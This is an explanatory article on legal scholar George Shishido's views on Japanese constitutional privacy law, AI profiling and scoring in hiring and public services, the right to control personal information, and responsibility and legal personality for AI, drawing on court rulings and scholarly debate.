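# George Shishido on constitutional rights, privacy and individual autonomy under AI

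## Shishido's work and the constitutional rights at stake

George Shishido (宍戸常寿, also romanised Joji) is a Japanese legal scholar at the University of Tokyo. He works on constitutional law and information law, the rules that govern media, telecommunications and personal data. He began studying at the university in 1993, taught at Tokyo Metropolitan University and Hitotsubashi University, returned in 2010 and became a full professor in 2013, according to *Never Forget the Why*, a University of Tokyo interview from November 2017. His first research was on constitutional adjudication in Germany. His books include *Constitutional Interpretation: Application and Development* (second edition 2014), a handbook of information law cases that he edited in 2018, and co-edited volumes on AI and law from 2018 and 2020. In 2024 the Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications gave him an award for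 his policy work, according to the university's notice, *宍戸常寿法曹養成専攻長が「情報通信月間」総務大臣表彰を受けました* (2024). He had chaired the ministry's study group on platform services, which dealt with illegal and harmful content online, and had contributed to amendments of the Broadcasting Act and of the statute on internet providers' liability. He has also advised the government on AI.

In the 2017 interview, Shishido called the Constitution "the infrastructure for running society democratically". He also warned that debates about new technology tend to begin with the means, such as a new law or a relaxed rule, before anyone has worked out what existing law covers and where it falls short. That mistake is easy to make with AI. Companies and public bodies use AI for profiling, the automated processing of personal data to analyse or predict traits such as health, reliability or job performance. Some also use it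 for scoring, which means turning the result into a number or rank and using that to decide how to treat a person. The relevant existing law starts with two articles of the Constitution, a few Supreme Court rulings on privacy, and a 1973 judgment about a graduate who lost his job.

### Articles 13 and 14

In the English text on the site of the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Article 13 of *The Constitution of Japan* (1946) begins: "All of the people shall be respected as individuals." Under its second sentence, the people's "right to life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness" must be "the supreme consideration in legislation and in other governmental affairs" as long as it "does not interfere with the public welfare". The state may therefore restrict the right for a sufficient public reason, such as the investigation of crime.

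The Constitution does not use the word privacy, so lawyers derive a right to privacy from Article 13. Dokkyo University's *秋合宿判例ゼミ用資料* (2009), a text for a student seminar on case law, sets out the argument. The articles from 14 onwards list important rights that states have often violated in the past, but the list was not meant to be complete. As society changes, people come to see another interest as indispensable to a person's existence as a person. That interest is then protected as a "new human right", with the pursuit of happiness in Article 13 as its textual basis. Some scholars have denied that Article 13 contains any enforceable right, because the phrase is vague and the Constitution already has a detailed catalogue of rights, but the Supreme Court did not adopt this view.

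Scholars disagree about what each sentence contributes. Kunifumi Saito (2019), in *プライバシーにおける「自律」と「信頼」* ("Autonomy" and "Trust" in Privacy), compares the main positions. Koji Sato, whose account became the prevailing one, reads the pursuit of happiness as a comprehensive guarantee of the rights a person needs to act and continue existing as an autonomous being. Yasuo Hasebe argues that the first sentence separately supports rights that work as trumps over the public welfare. In his view, the state violates such a right when it denies someone equal standing as a moral judge and agent, while the second sentence protects only a general freedom of action, which gives way to the public welfare. The choice between these readings matters in practice because a person who objects to a machine's verdict would presumably do better with a trump than with a general freedom.

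Article 14 makes all people "equal under the law" and forbids discrimination "in political, economic or social relations" on grounds of race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. The 1973 case concerned creed.

### Privacy in the Supreme Court

On 21 June 1962, a police officer photographed the front of a student march in Kyoto because the marchers were walking seven or eight abreast, although their permit required rows of four. One marcher, on trial for obstructing official duties and causing bodily injury, argued that the officer needed consent or a warrant to take the picture. The Supreme Court of Japan decided the case in its *Judgment concerning the constitutionality of Kyoto City Ordinance No. 10 of 1954* (1969). The Grand Bench, the full court of fifteen justices, read Article 13 as protecting citizens' freedom in private life against state power, including the police. From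 this it derived a right not to have one's face or appearance photographed without consent or good reason, but it left open whether to call this a "right of portrait".

They also limited it for the public welfare. Police may photograph a person without consent or a warrant if a crime is under way or has just taken place, evidence urgently needs preserving, and the method is appropriate and within generally allowable limits. The officer in Kyoto met all these conditions, so the student lost the case.

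Sato's definition of privacy, which Saito quotes from a 2011 textbook, goes well beyond freedom from intrusion. It describes privacy as the right of an individual, as a morally autonomous being, to pursue ends that he or she judges to be good, to communicate with others, and to choose how far to disclose information about his or her own existence. Japanese lawyers call this the right to control one's own information. It is close to the German idea of "informational self-determination," under which a person decides who may collect, use and pass on information about them.

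Sato distinguished two kinds of information. The first bears on a person's existence as a moral being, and the state may not, in principle, collect, use or disclose it against the person's will. The second, which Sato called outlying information, concerns external matters with no direct bearing on moral autonomy, such as a name or address. The state may acquire, hold and use outlying information for a legitimate purpose and by proper means without infringing privacy. Scholars later argued over whether this distinction can hold when software infers intimate facts from trivial ones.

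In November 2006 one higher court, the Osaka High Court, upheld a right of this kind in a case about Juki-Net. This network lets municipal, prefectural and national bodies share four items from the resident register (name, date of birth, sex and address), along with each resident's code number and a record of changes. By April 2005 the law allowed its use for 275 types of administrative work. Residents who had not consented sued to have their codes deleted. The court held that Article 13 guarantees a right to control one's personal information and that this right covers even the four register items. It also found a concrete risk that agencies would use the code to link records at times and to an extent that residents could not foresee.

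The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the relationship between the act of an administrative organ* (2008) reversed that decision. The justices started from a narrower liberty not to have one's personal information disclosed to a third party or made public without good reason. On the confidentiality of the data, they noted that people already have to reveal their name, birth date, sex and address to a certain circle of others, and that nothing on the network related to anyone's inner mind. They then checked that the system had a basis in statute and served a legitimate administrative purpose. Finally, they found no technical or legal defects that would create a concrete risk of disclosure beyond that basis or purpose, citing the penalties for misuse, the oversight bodies, and the absence of any organisation able to manage all the records centrally. They therefore held that the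 system could run without residents' consent.

My Number was a harder case because the data were far more sensitive. The system gives every resident a twelve-digit number that agencies use for social security, tax, disaster response and similar work. The Supreme Court of Japan repeated the 2008 formula in its *Judgment concerning Article 13 of the Constitution* (2023). The justices acknowledged that the records include highly confidential information, such as income and benefit history, and that someone could in theory use the number to match records and analyse individuals.

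The court based its decision on the system's legal and technical design. The statute limits how the number may be used, forbids agencies to share the data except in listed cases, and sets heavier penalties than general data law. An independent commission supervises the system. Each agency keeps its own records, and agencies exchange data over a closed, encrypted network, using codes that cannot be used to work out the number. The court found no legal or technical deficiency that created a concrete risk of improper disclosure, and it unanimously dismissed the appeal.

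As of its 2023 judgment, the Supreme Court has not adopted the right to control one's own information. The phrase appears in the 2008 judgment only in the summary of the High Court's decision, and it does not appear in the 2023 judgment. In 2008 the justices also said that the residents' claim to decide for themselves how others handle their private information failed for the same reasons, which leaves open whether such an interest exists. Some scholars read the 2008 ruling more generously. Saito notes that Misaki Maki, in a 2018 textbook written with Shishido and another colleague, takes it to recognise the right in its defensive form, as a protection against the state.

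Shishido himself takes a different view in a 2017 chapter that Saito summarises. He treats the Court's rulings as decisions about outlying information, and he thinks the logic of individual rights is the wrong remedy for problems of that kind. He prefers stronger rule-of-law controls on the state, such as requiring a statutory basis, and a "structural review" of whether a system is secure. His view fits the justices' reasoning in 2008 and 2023, which was mostly about the design of a system. It also fits the argument in Saito (2012), *Legal aspects of a Portrait as Personally Identifiable Information*, that the Court's "freedom in one's private life" is a barrier against police interference and differs from a right to dignity.

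The Court's formula guards against disclosure, which limits the protection it offers against profiling. If an agency draws a damaging conclusion about someone from records it lawfully holds and shares that conclusion with nobody else, it is hard to say what the agency has disclosed.

### Companies and indirect effect

These privacy rulings all concern the state, but companies do most of the scoring. Under the doctrine of indirect effect, constitutional rights apply to disputes between private parties only through ordinary law, such as the general clauses of the Civil Code. The leading case is *Mitsubishi Jushi*.

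The company of that name hired a university graduate in 1963 on three months' probation and refused to keep him on shortly before the period ended. It accused him of concealing, among other things, his part in student protests against the revision of the security treaty with the United States. The Tokyo High Court sided with the graduate. It reasoned that an employer, as the stronger party, may not intrude on the freedom of thought that Article 19 protects. It added that discrimination over beliefs violates Article 14 and the Labour Standards Act.

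On 12 December 1973 the Grand Bench of the Supreme Court of Japan overturned that decision. It held that the constitutional guarantees of freedom and equality govern relations between the state and the individual. The court reasoned that when the freedoms of private parties conflict, a free society leaves them to resolve it themselves, and the law steps in only when one side's intrusion goes beyond what society can tolerate.

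The justices accepted that a private party can dominate another so thoroughly that the weaker one has to submit, but they refused to make an exception for such cases. They reasoned that private dominance varies so much in manner, degree and scale that courts could hardly say when it equals state power, and that only the state has a legal monopoly of power. Anyone harmed by a private party must therefore rely on legislation, Articles 1 and 90 of the Civil Code (Article 90 voids transactions that offend public policy), or tort law.

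Employers also have constitutional freedoms. The Court read Articles 22 and 29, which protect occupation and property, as giving companies the freedom to choose whom to hire. Unless a statute or other special restriction applies, a company may reject applicants for their beliefs and question them about related matters. The justices explained that a company uses past conduct to predict how a person will behave after joining, and that the prediction may rest partly on the temperament and political leanings the conduct suggests. The Court thus found lawful a practice that differs from automated profiling only in being done by people.

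Employees have more legal protection than applicants. The Labour Standards Act forbids discrimination by creed in working conditions, and the Court read this to cover dismissal. It treated the refusal at the end of probation as a dismissal, which requires objectively reasonable grounds that society would accept as appropriate. It sent the case back for a further hearing on whether such grounds existed. By the same logic, the law restricts an employer much less when it uses a score to reject an applicant than when it uses one to dismiss an employee.

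The doctrine extends to Article 13. In a later case about a private high school's rule and its advice that a pupil withdraw, the Supreme Court of Japan said that the question of whether either directly violated that article did not arise. It then accepted the lower court's finding that the rule was not unreasonable by the standards of society.

Tort law has nevertheless given people some protection. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not the act of photographing a person's face* (2005) recognised a legally protected personal interest in not being photographed without good reason, extending the 1969 idea to claims for damages. Two years earlier, the Court had ruled against Waseda University, a private institution. As Saito recounts, the university had given the police a list of people attending a lecture by Jiang Zemin, with their student numbers, names, addresses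 and telephone numbers. The justices regarded these as simple identifying details with no great need for secrecy, but they found a tort because the university had betrayed the attendees' reasonable expectation that it would manage the information properly. Scholars still disagree about whether that judgment depends on a right to control one's own information or is better explained by a duty not to betray the trust of people who hand over their data.

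## Profiling, scoring and control of personal information, 2017 to 2020

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional scholar at Keio University, wrote many of the best-known Japanese arguments about profiling. He and Shishido have contributed to the same books, so it is easy to credit one with the other's views. Yamamoto wrote the chapter on whether AI takes away human dignity in Shishido, Kudo and colleagues' *ロボット・AIと法* (Robots, AI and Law, 2018). Shishido co-edited the book and wrote its opening survey, where he introduces Yamamoto's chapter as an analysis of respect for the individual in four layers. In the survey, Shishido advises lawyers to reflect on what the law has always valued, and then work out calmly what current law can do about AI.

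*AI to Shakai to Ho* (AI, Society and Law; Shishido, Ooya and colleagues, 2020) collects two years of roundtables between lawyers and technologists. Shishido moderated them, so the panellists' opinions are not evidence of his own. In a 2021 description of the book, he says in general terms that as long as AI remains a human "tool", society must preserve values such as freedom and fairness.

### Shishido on profiling

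Shishido makes a more specific proposal in his chapter of *憲法論3.0* (Constitutional Theory 3.0; Kamei, Shishido and colleagues, 2022), a report by a study group at the PHP think tank. He suggests sorting rights over information by the kind of freedom they give a person. Yamamoto belonged to the same group and wrote a separate chapter.

"Freedom from data" means that others do not turn a person or their conduct into data. Its core is an undisturbed private life, which older guarantees such as the secrecy of communications and the inviolability of the home also protect. "Freedom to data" means being able to access and manage data, which for an individual is a claim to control their own information. "Freedom through data" covers the benefits people gain from data, such as news that helps them decide as voters or consumers.

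Shishido places rules on profiling and scoring under freedom from data. With such rules, he says, people can refuse to let others turn their way of being into data at a deep level or create new data about them. This goes further than the Supreme Court's formula because it would also cover a prediction that a company keeps to itself. But Shishido only classifies these rules and does not say which profiles the law should forbid or what a person could demand from a private company.

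Shishido begins his argument about autonomy by criticising the traditional ideal. Modern law assumed that individuals were autonomous and much alike, which also pushed them into standard ways of living. Digital services could in principle fit each person better, but he warns that they may produce what he calls the individual whom technology gets ahead of. Systems infer what such people think and feel, and form a "self" for them in advance. Faced with more data than they can handle, these people end up choosing from whatever options a service is designed to present. Shishido concedes that they may be happier, but he says a society is no longer centred on human beings if its members give up most of their chances to decide for themselves in exchange for comfort and efficiency.

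He looks largely to the state for a remedy. Governments have long used market regulation, infrastructure and social security to try to close the gap between real people and the ideal individual. Shishido wants them to do the same in the digital world, with measures that include universal access to networks and protection against domination by technology. He also warns that the state could use the same power to dominate people itself, so he thinks it should specify what it will use data for, explain its safeguards to the public and accept independent supervision. Earlier, in a July 2014 written opinion for a government study group, he asked officials to align the law on data held by public bodies with the law for companies wherever possible, and to give concrete reasons for any exception.

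The 2022 chapter does not settle whether consent can justify profiling, although Shishido's point about unmanageable amounts of data is a reason for doubt. In JIPDEC's *ビジネス変革とプライバシー保護の両立* (Combining Business Transformation and Privacy Protection), a discussion of the government's 2020 guidebook on corporate privacy, he also observed that data companies collect incidentally can acquire unexpected value. This is another reason for doubt, because people who consent to the collection of their data can hardly weigh up a use that nobody has thought of.

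Shishido discusses discrimination only briefly. He says that those who govern data systems must detect and assess risks in real time, including the risk of unjust discrimination, but he does not explain in the chapter how Article 14 applies to a score. Yamamoto gives a more detailed argument.

### An applicant whom every company rejects

Suppose a graduate applies to ten companies that all screen applicants with the same AI system. The system gives her a low score, and all ten reject her without telling her why. Yamamoto discussed this kind of hiring in an interview with the magazine *Works* (2019). As he describes it, a system learns from large amounts of data, groups people who share certain attributes, and links each group to a likely level of ability or type of behaviour. It then uses the group that fits a new person to predict how they will do.

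The system may invade the graduate's privacy by inferring things the graduate never disclosed. Ayumi Yamori of the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu told *Works* that companies can infer someone's race, sexual orientation or gender identity by combining fairly harmless data. Japanese law generally requires a business to get consent before acquiring data in sensitive categories, but this requirement gives little protection if the business can infer the same facts from data it already holds.

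Respect for the individual raises a different problem, which lies in the judgment itself. Yamamoto argues that a system can only estimate how probable something is for members of a group, however finely it divides people. It judges a "data double", which always differs somewhat from the living person. Some of the difference comes from missing data. For example, what colleagues say about their boss in the office toilets may be revealing, but privacy keeps it out of the records. Yamamoto compares judging people by group with the old status system, in which a farmer's child had to be a farmer, and he reads respect for the individual as a rejection of such judgments.

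Human recruiters generalise too, so the complaint against AI in hiring cannot rest only on its use of statistics. Recruiters favour graduates of certain universities, and in *Mitsubishi Jushi* the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may predict an applicant's behaviour from past conduct. Yamamoto acknowledges human bias and does not want to ban AI from hiring. A tired recruiter with thousands of application forms also fails to treat people as individuals, and a machine might notice strengths that a person would miss. The complaint is strongest when a score decides the matter and the applicant has no chance to show that she differs from her group.

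Equality is relevant if the system has learned from discriminatory decisions. If the companies used to favour men, their records may lead the system to give higher scores to hobbies, courses or career patterns that are more common among men. Deleting the field for sex would not remove these proxies. Hideki Ishida of IBM Japan accepted in *Works* that AI can learn a company's bias about sex or education, but he argued that developers can also design an algorithm to control it. His point is fair, since software is easier to test on thousands of cases than a recruiter is. But the system may also mark down a group that matches none of the traits in Article 14, such as people who fill in forms late at night. In that case, the graduate would probably do better to invoke respect for the individual than equality.

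Finally, she has no way of knowing what to change. Yamamoto says that applicants rejected by a human interviewer can at least suspect that they phrased something badly or seemed rude. With an AI system, they don't know which data counted or how much. The shared system makes this worse, because ten different interviewers would have given her ten separate chances. Yamori describes the same danger on a larger scale. Banks, landlords and employers have mostly used separate criteria, so a person rejected by one could still be accepted by another. If they all rely on a common score, a person rejected by one can be rejected by all of them and end up in what Yamori calls a "virtual slum". Her team estimated that this could happen to 340 to 540 million people in the G20 countries, but the figure is a hypothetical projection, not a count of people harmed.

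Yamamoto's remedy is transparency and accountability. Companies should say in advance what data they use, for what purpose and with what weight, and afterwards explain the result and who is responsible for it, so that the applicant can dispute it. An explanation would not always help her do better next time, though. Satoshi Hara of Osaka University told *Works* that the most common methods of explaining AI in 2019 showed which items had influenced a result, and that people still had to interpret them. If the decisive item is the university she attended, she can object to its use, but she cannot change where she studied. Yamamoto also points out that making predictions more accurate usually requires more data, which makes the intrusion on privacy worse.

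### The Rikunabi case

In 2019 a scoring service for recruiters caused a scandal in Japan. Recruit Career, which ran the job-hunting site Rikunabi, had used students' browsing records to estimate how likely each was to decline a job offer. It sold the scores to more than thirty companies. Recruit Career said the buyers had promised not to use the scores to decide whom to hire.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection authority, issued a formal recommendation in August 2019 after finding that Recruit Career had given other companies the data of nearly 8,000 students without the consent that the APPI requires. In December the Commission raised the figure to about 26,000. It also criticised an earlier version of the service, in which Recruit Career had left out names and treated consent as unnecessary despite knowing that its clients could identify the students.

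These findings deal mainly with consent and the transfer of data, and do not settle whether it is wrong to score a student by the behaviour of similar students. They might not help the graduate with ten rejections, because each employer could run the system on data she had submitted herself. Shishido's 2022 chapter does not mention Rikunabi, although his idea of freedom from data would cover making the scores as well as selling them.

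### The dispute over the right to control one's own information

By the spring of 2020, the Diet was considering a bill to prohibit businesses from using personal information improperly. In a published dialogue with Yamamoto, *自己情報コントロール権をめぐって* (On the Right to Control One's Own Information, 2020), Masahiro Sogabe of Kyoto University said that the right to control one's own information could not easily explain such a rule. He asked why, if privacy means control, the law should restrict a use the person has agreed to.

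Sogabe's basic doubt is that control over personal information is usually a means to something else. Except with information close to their moral existence, he argues, people want to avoid unfair treatment, and consent and rights of access help them do so. Yamamoto replied that many constitutional rights are also means. Free expression, for example, serves self-fulfilment and self-government, yet the Constitution protects expression itself. He also cited the American scholar David Strauss, who argues that many rights are rules for preventing later violations of deeper values.

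Sogabe accepted this. He said he was not entirely rejecting control as a fundamental right, but objected to treating it as the whole of privacy. A statute could, for example, limit the kinds of information that employers may use in hiring. That would protect applicants without asking each of them to control anything, and he did not see where such a measure would fit in the control theory. Yamamoto answered that a right can also guide the state when it designs general safeguards. In the hiring example, though, Sogabe's argument is stronger. The graduate could refuse to let the ten companies score her, but she would probably lose her chance of a job, whereas a statutory limit would protect her without requiring her to refuse.

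Sogabe and Yamamoto also disagree about what follows from the failure of consent. Murakami (2023), in *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察* (A Study towards Classifying Rights to Informational Privacy), notes that connected devices, big data and AI have made effective consent difficult. Sogabe regards the idea that people read every privacy policy as an untenable fiction. Yamamoto agrees about the facts but wants to improve the conditions in which people choose, for instance by using competition law against dominant platforms. He would also have people make fewer decisions, perhaps by choosing one trustworthy "information bank" to manage their data and handle the individual consents. This preserves self-determination as an ideal but brings his position closer to Sogabe's, because it gives up much of the detailed control that the name of the right suggests.

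Scholars now give many reasons for protecting privacy, well beyond the freedom to form intimate relationships, and they have stretched "control" and "own information" to fit them all. Otonashi's doctoral thesis, *プライバシー権の再構成* (Reconstructing the Right to Privacy), therefore proposes replacing the right to control one's own information with a right to its proper handling. Sogabe finds this wording attractive because it covers security, limits on use and, where it matters, consent.

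Yamamoto's best reply is the case of a company whose outlook you detest, which holds a detailed digital copy of you and manages it impeccably. A right to control would let you take the copy back, but a right to proper handling might not. This is probably the crux, because Sogabe himself says that the control theory matters most when someone refuses to share information even though sharing would do no objective harm. How much weight you give that refusal depends on whether you think people should be able to choose who knows them, even for reasons others find silly.

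Saito bases the theory of privacy as trust on relationships and presents it as a supplement to the right to control, not a replacement. In this theory, autonomy still protects the core of privacy, while trust protects outlying information that people give to private parties. The best evidence for the theory is the Waseda judgment, which rested on the betrayal of the attendees' expectations. Yamamoto could also cite that judgment, in which the Court called it natural for people not to want even simple details disclosed to those they have not chosen. Sogabe suggests in the dialogue that both readings can be right if trust is one of several foundations of the right to control.

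Trust is harder to apply to large platforms. The American scholar Jack Balkin argues that platforms owe their users duties of loyalty and care, as doctors do to patients, because platforms know far more than their users. Yamamoto cites Lina Khan and David Pozen's objection that patients understand that a doctor provides treatment, but users may not even know how a platform makes money, and the platform must also consider its shareholders. Yamamoto adds that Balkin's theory suits the United States, where constitutional rights do not reach private disputes, and that Japan may not need it. He also thinks it leaves the content of the duties unclear. Saito answers that a right to control would not avoid this difficulty, since society has not yet developed firm norms for such relationships.

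Shishido does not clearly belong to any of these camps. In 2017 he preferred rule-of-law controls and a review of a system's structure to individual rights over outlying information. But Yamamoto reports that the two of them agreed at a 2020 roundtable that a right to move one's data between platforms might have to be a fundamental right, because people need freedom of movement in digital space too. In the 2022 chapter Shishido calls for more attention to individual rights, and lists a right to proper treatment in digital procedures among those a declaration of digital rights might contain. He recognises control as one form of freedom to data but does not base everything else on it.

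This resembles Sogabe's view that control is only part of privacy. But on profiling, Shishido writes of excluding the creation of new data, which is a stronger demand than proper handling. A company could make an accurate score, store it securely and use it fairly, and the person scored might still object to its existence.

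## Personhood, responsibility and AI in public services, 2023

A person who objects to being scored assumes that something about people should be left alone. Shishido discussed what lawyers mean by a person at a University of Tokyo round-table on 18 October 2023, which the university published in March 2024 as Kim, Shishido and colleagues' *座談会「AIと法」* (AI and Law, 2023). The other speakers were Fujio Toriumi, a computer scientist at the university, Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in South Korea, and the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima, who chaired. Shishido often raises a possibility in the conversation without committing himself to it.

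### Two meanings of personality

Nakajima doubted that the philosopher Tetsujiro Inoue was right to translate "personality" as *jinkaku*. He thinks personality is a matter of relationships, not something one owns, so he sees no point in arguing about whether an AI has it. He would rather ask what relationship people should have with AI.

Shishido answered that lawyers use *jinkaku* (personality) in two ways. In the first, it means the capacity to hold rights and duties. If you lend money to a company, you have a right to repayment and the company has a duty to repay, so both of you have personality in this sense, even though the company has no body. The second meaning appears in "personality rights", a term that covers privacy, reputation and LGBT issues. Here personality belongs to a living human being who bleeds when cut and whose dignity others can injure.

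In Shishido's account, the modern law that took shape in the nineteenth-century West used one word for both the party who makes contracts and the creature who feels pain. It assumed that the two are the same and that this person is rational. He says they have since separated completely, through two world wars, the other upheavals of the twentieth century and, more recently, fake news, but he does not explain how each of these events separated them. Companies are a clearer example of the separation. Takehiro Ooya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, describes them in his notes *自律と責任における顕教と密教* (2016) as actors that bear responsibility without having a "soul".

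Shishido asks, but does not answer, whether AI will lead people to join the two meanings again, this time with AI included, to divide them further, or to rethink them.

The distinction matters for dignity because a legislature could give an AI the first kind of personality without the second. Letting an AI own property and owe debts, for example, would not show that anyone could hurt it. Humans face the reverse problem, since a welfare office can correctly record and process a woman's identity number, bank account and entitlements without anyone noticing that she is too ill to open her post. She has lost nothing as an endpoint, so respect for the individual under Article 13 would not help her if it covered only endpoints. Shishido warned in his 2024 slides, *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見*, that AI could erode respect for the individual or for personality without people noticing, and the woman's case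 is one way this could happen.

In *AGIと社会と人類と*, Ooya draws a related distinction when discussing whether the law should recognise artificial general intelligence as a person. He separates essential personality, which people defend as a matter of duty, from instrumental personality, which they justify by its consequences. Ooya classifies reasons for recognising a person, while Shishido classifies what the word refers to. On either account, making an AI a legal person for convenience would not commit anyone to treating it as a being with dignity.

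### Responsibility for what an AI does

As one option, Shishido proposed treating AI as a tool, so that a human is always ultimately responsible for its use. He wants the law to make clear whether that is the developer, the company that deployed it, the user or an employee. He suggested building on the law of agency, under which one person can act for another and the legal effects fall on the person represented. By analogy, if a shop's ordering software bought too much stock, the shop would have to pay the supplier, just as if an employee had placed the order.

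The analogy works well for contracts, but less well when a system injures a stranger. Agency law provides no way to divide the cost of an accident between a developer and a user, and the software never acted for the developer as it did for the shop. Shishido lists who might be responsible but offers no rule for choosing between them.

In 2016, Ooya had already described a harder case, in which a system learns and changes in ways that nobody could predict. Designers are usually liable for damage that they foresaw or should have foreseen, but such a system may cause harm that is not the fault of the designer, the user or the victim. On one view, lawmakers gave companies legal personality for practical reasons, and Ooya asked whether they could do the same for a "machine intelligence" to fill this gap. But in his notes, he also mentions liability without fault, as in Japan's statute on nuclear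 damage. A similar rule for AI would fill the gap while still treating AI as a tool, because the operator would have to pay even if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

If the machine were liable, it would also need a source of money. 四方 (2023), in *AI（人工知能）の私法上の法的性質についての一考察*, discusses the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage, which allowed someone without legal personality to do business. An AI with such a fund could pay its debts up to a limit, but a human or a company would still have to supply the money.

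Victims need a remedy as well as a named responsible party. A week before the discussion, Shishido spoke at the first meeting of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2023), which the prime minister chaired. Other members had asked who should pay after an accident with a self-driving car. Shishido said that such disputes go to court if nothing else resolves them, and that people worry about how long a case will take and whether they will get a remedy at all. He asked the government to include the courts in its digital reforms.

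In Shishido's view, an AI is a tool and not a person, so people bear the responsibility and receive the benefits. He also thinks this view depends on what it means for responsibility to rest with a person, which lawyers cannot answer alone. He wants the answer to draw on philosophy, the public's sense of what is right, and science, so that the debate does not lose touch with the technology. He said Japan has no proper forum for such a discussion.

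A statute could make an employee responsible for every AI recommendation she approves, even if she approves hundreds a day and has no means of checking them. That would not settle whether she deserves blame, which depends on how much control a person needs before an act counts as her own.

Kim objected to the tool view itself. Kim compared the liberal model of human relations to a game of catch, where one person throws, another catches, and each answers for their own part. In a tug-of-war, by contrast, everyone's movement depends on everyone else's, so responsibility belongs to the whole group. Kim thought treating AI as a tool would return society to the liberal model and hide the ties between people, and that AI would then probably widen the gaps between them.

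Shishido agreed that the tool view leads back to the first model. He then described a mountain in premodern times that had a lord, but where villagers could gather firewood when they needed it. The lord and villagers had overlapping shares in the mountain, and no one had complete control. He suggested that modern law reduced such arrangements to links between separate persons because people lacked the technology to track anything more complicated. AI might make these ties visible again, including feelings that nobody can put a price on, and so help society govern them.

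Kim's tug-of-war probably better describes how AI causes harm, since developers, data suppliers, managers and users all have some influence. But an injured person needs to know whom to sue, and if everyone is responsible, each party can blame the others. Shishido's suggestion about the mountain has a different problem. To make people's ties and feelings visible, someone would have to turn them into data, and in his 2022 chapter he had defended people's freedom from that. He did not return to this conflict in the discussion.

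### A benefit that the AI refuses

Japanese local authorities have a practical reason to use AI, because the population is shrinking and fewer people want to work for them. Kurokawa (2023), in *「法律による行政の原理」から見た行政過程でのAI活用*, mentions that Saitama City used AI in 2017 to match children with nursery places. Shishido said in Kim and colleagues' discussion that few authorities can still plan ahead for such changes, and that the others may adopt a system they do not understand. They would then have no reason to give for paying one resident a benefit and refusing another except the AI's output. He compared this to a message from a god and called it very dangerous.

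Suppose an office refuses a mother's application in this way. Like the graduate whom ten companies rejected, she has nothing specific to dispute. Article 8 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to give reasons when it refuses an application. In a lecture summarised in Chiba Prefecture's *政策法務ニュースレター* (2017), Professor Suzuki of Meiji Gakuin University explained that this duty is so important because a refused applicant, unlike someone facing a penalty or the loss of a licence, gets no hearing or chance to explain before the decision. The stated reasons are therefore all that justifies it.

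The duty may not cover every benefit, because it applies only to what Japanese lawyers call a "disposition", a formal exercise of official power. If a decision is not a disposition, the applicant cannot rely on Article 8 to demand reasons. According to the Institute of Administrative Management's *我が国における政府系給付金の処分性* (2023), courts have described government payments as more like contracts, in which the state accepts a citizen's request for money. The institute examined ten cases in which the parties disputed whether a decision on a national benefit was a disposition.

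Human officials do not always explain themselves well either. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *行政手続法事務取扱ガイドライン* (2024, revised 2026) quotes a January 2022 review, which found that authorities needed a better basic understanding of rules such as the duty to give reasons. An AI would make this problem worse if it left the official with no reasons to find.

There is some evidence that the danger is real. NIBEN Frontier's *生成AIと法律実務* (2024) recounts how the Dutch authorities used a machine-learning algorithm to look for fraud in benefits and tax refunds, and wrongly made people in poor areas repay childcare benefits. This differs slightly from Shishido's case, because those families had to return money they had already received. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026) is closer. She compares two hypothetical cases, a fully automated welfare decision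 and a partly automated licensing procedure, and concludes that automation may weaken the right to be heard, the right to adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight.

Shishido's example is still mostly a warning about what could happen in Japan, rather than a description of current practice. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2025 interim summary, *行政通則法的観点からのAI利活用調査研究会 中間整理（概要）*, found that authorities mostly used AI cautiously, to assist with parts of a task or to inform an official's judgement.

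Shishido's remedy is to start with a need that staff have defined. For example, staff may want to understand an applicant better, predict what will happen to that person in three months or three years, choose a benefit accordingly and provide support along the way. If they lack the people or information to do all this, they can ask AI developers to help with the part they cannot manage. An official who knows what need the system was built to meet has at least a chance of explaining its result to the mother.

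But staff might define the need as processing more applications, which would not help her much. Shishido's remarks to the council partly answer this objection. In October he noted that the "users" of a digital service include authorities, their employees, companies and citizens, whose interests sometimes conflict. At the December 2023 meeting he proposed mapping people's needs over their whole lives, from the resident's point of view, and showing which needs no service yet meets.

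The remedy has another difficulty, which he does not mention. Forecasting what will happen to someone in three years is profiling, and his 2022 chapter favoured rules that would let people refuse it. A forecast that prompts an official to offer help is easier to defend than one that leads an official to refuse it. But the same forecast can also give the office a reason to turn a family down, if it shows that they will probably manage without support.

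Shishido also wants some contact between people in the physical world. Even if an AI makes the preliminary decision and the money is sent electronically, he says, someone must be able to check that the account holder exists and is the intended recipient. He allows that a telephone call might be enough. Local authorities, welfare councils and parent-teacher associations can provide such contact, and he thinks society must take more care to preserve these ties as AI advances.

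This demand follows from his account of personality, since it connects the endpoint in the records to a living person, but it is weaker than a right to human review of the decision. A clerk could meet the mother, confirm who she is and repeat the AI's refusal, and the office would have met this demand of Shishido's in full. To protect her, the clerk would also need access to the AI's reasons and the power to change the decision.

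### What people want from an official

Kim was surprised that anyone moving between two Tokyo wards had to report their departure to one office and their arrival to the other. In South Korea, a single notice to the new district is enough. But Kim came to admire the Japanese ward office and doubted that residents would ever accept AI in place of its staff. Shishido replied that authorities turn to AI because they can no longer keep the service going, although hiring more officials is another possibility.

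Toriumi asked what residents want from the person at the counter. If they want the reassurance of a patient, detailed explanation, a friendly face on a screen could give it to them. He thought AI could supply what people look for in a human official once someone had identified it. He gave the example of airport passport control, where machines compare travellers' faces with their passports, and said that nobody misses the human officer, because people trust the machine.

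Kim thought this left out the fiduciary relationship, in which a professional owes loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. A client who loses a case or a patient who does not recover can still trust that the professional took their problem seriously. Kim argued that people cannot have this relationship with an AI in medicine or law, where they reveal their bodies and secrets, because the relationship requires the other party to have personality.

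Shishido was less sure. He said some people would rather be seen by an AI than by a human, especially if the AI is not connected to anything else. Someone who would hesitate to visit a doctor might happily show a camera a small cut and ask which ointment to use. He also thought the Japanese expect fiduciary care from too many people, including civil servants, railway staff and assistants in mobile phone shops, and that this is why they get so angry when a train stops.

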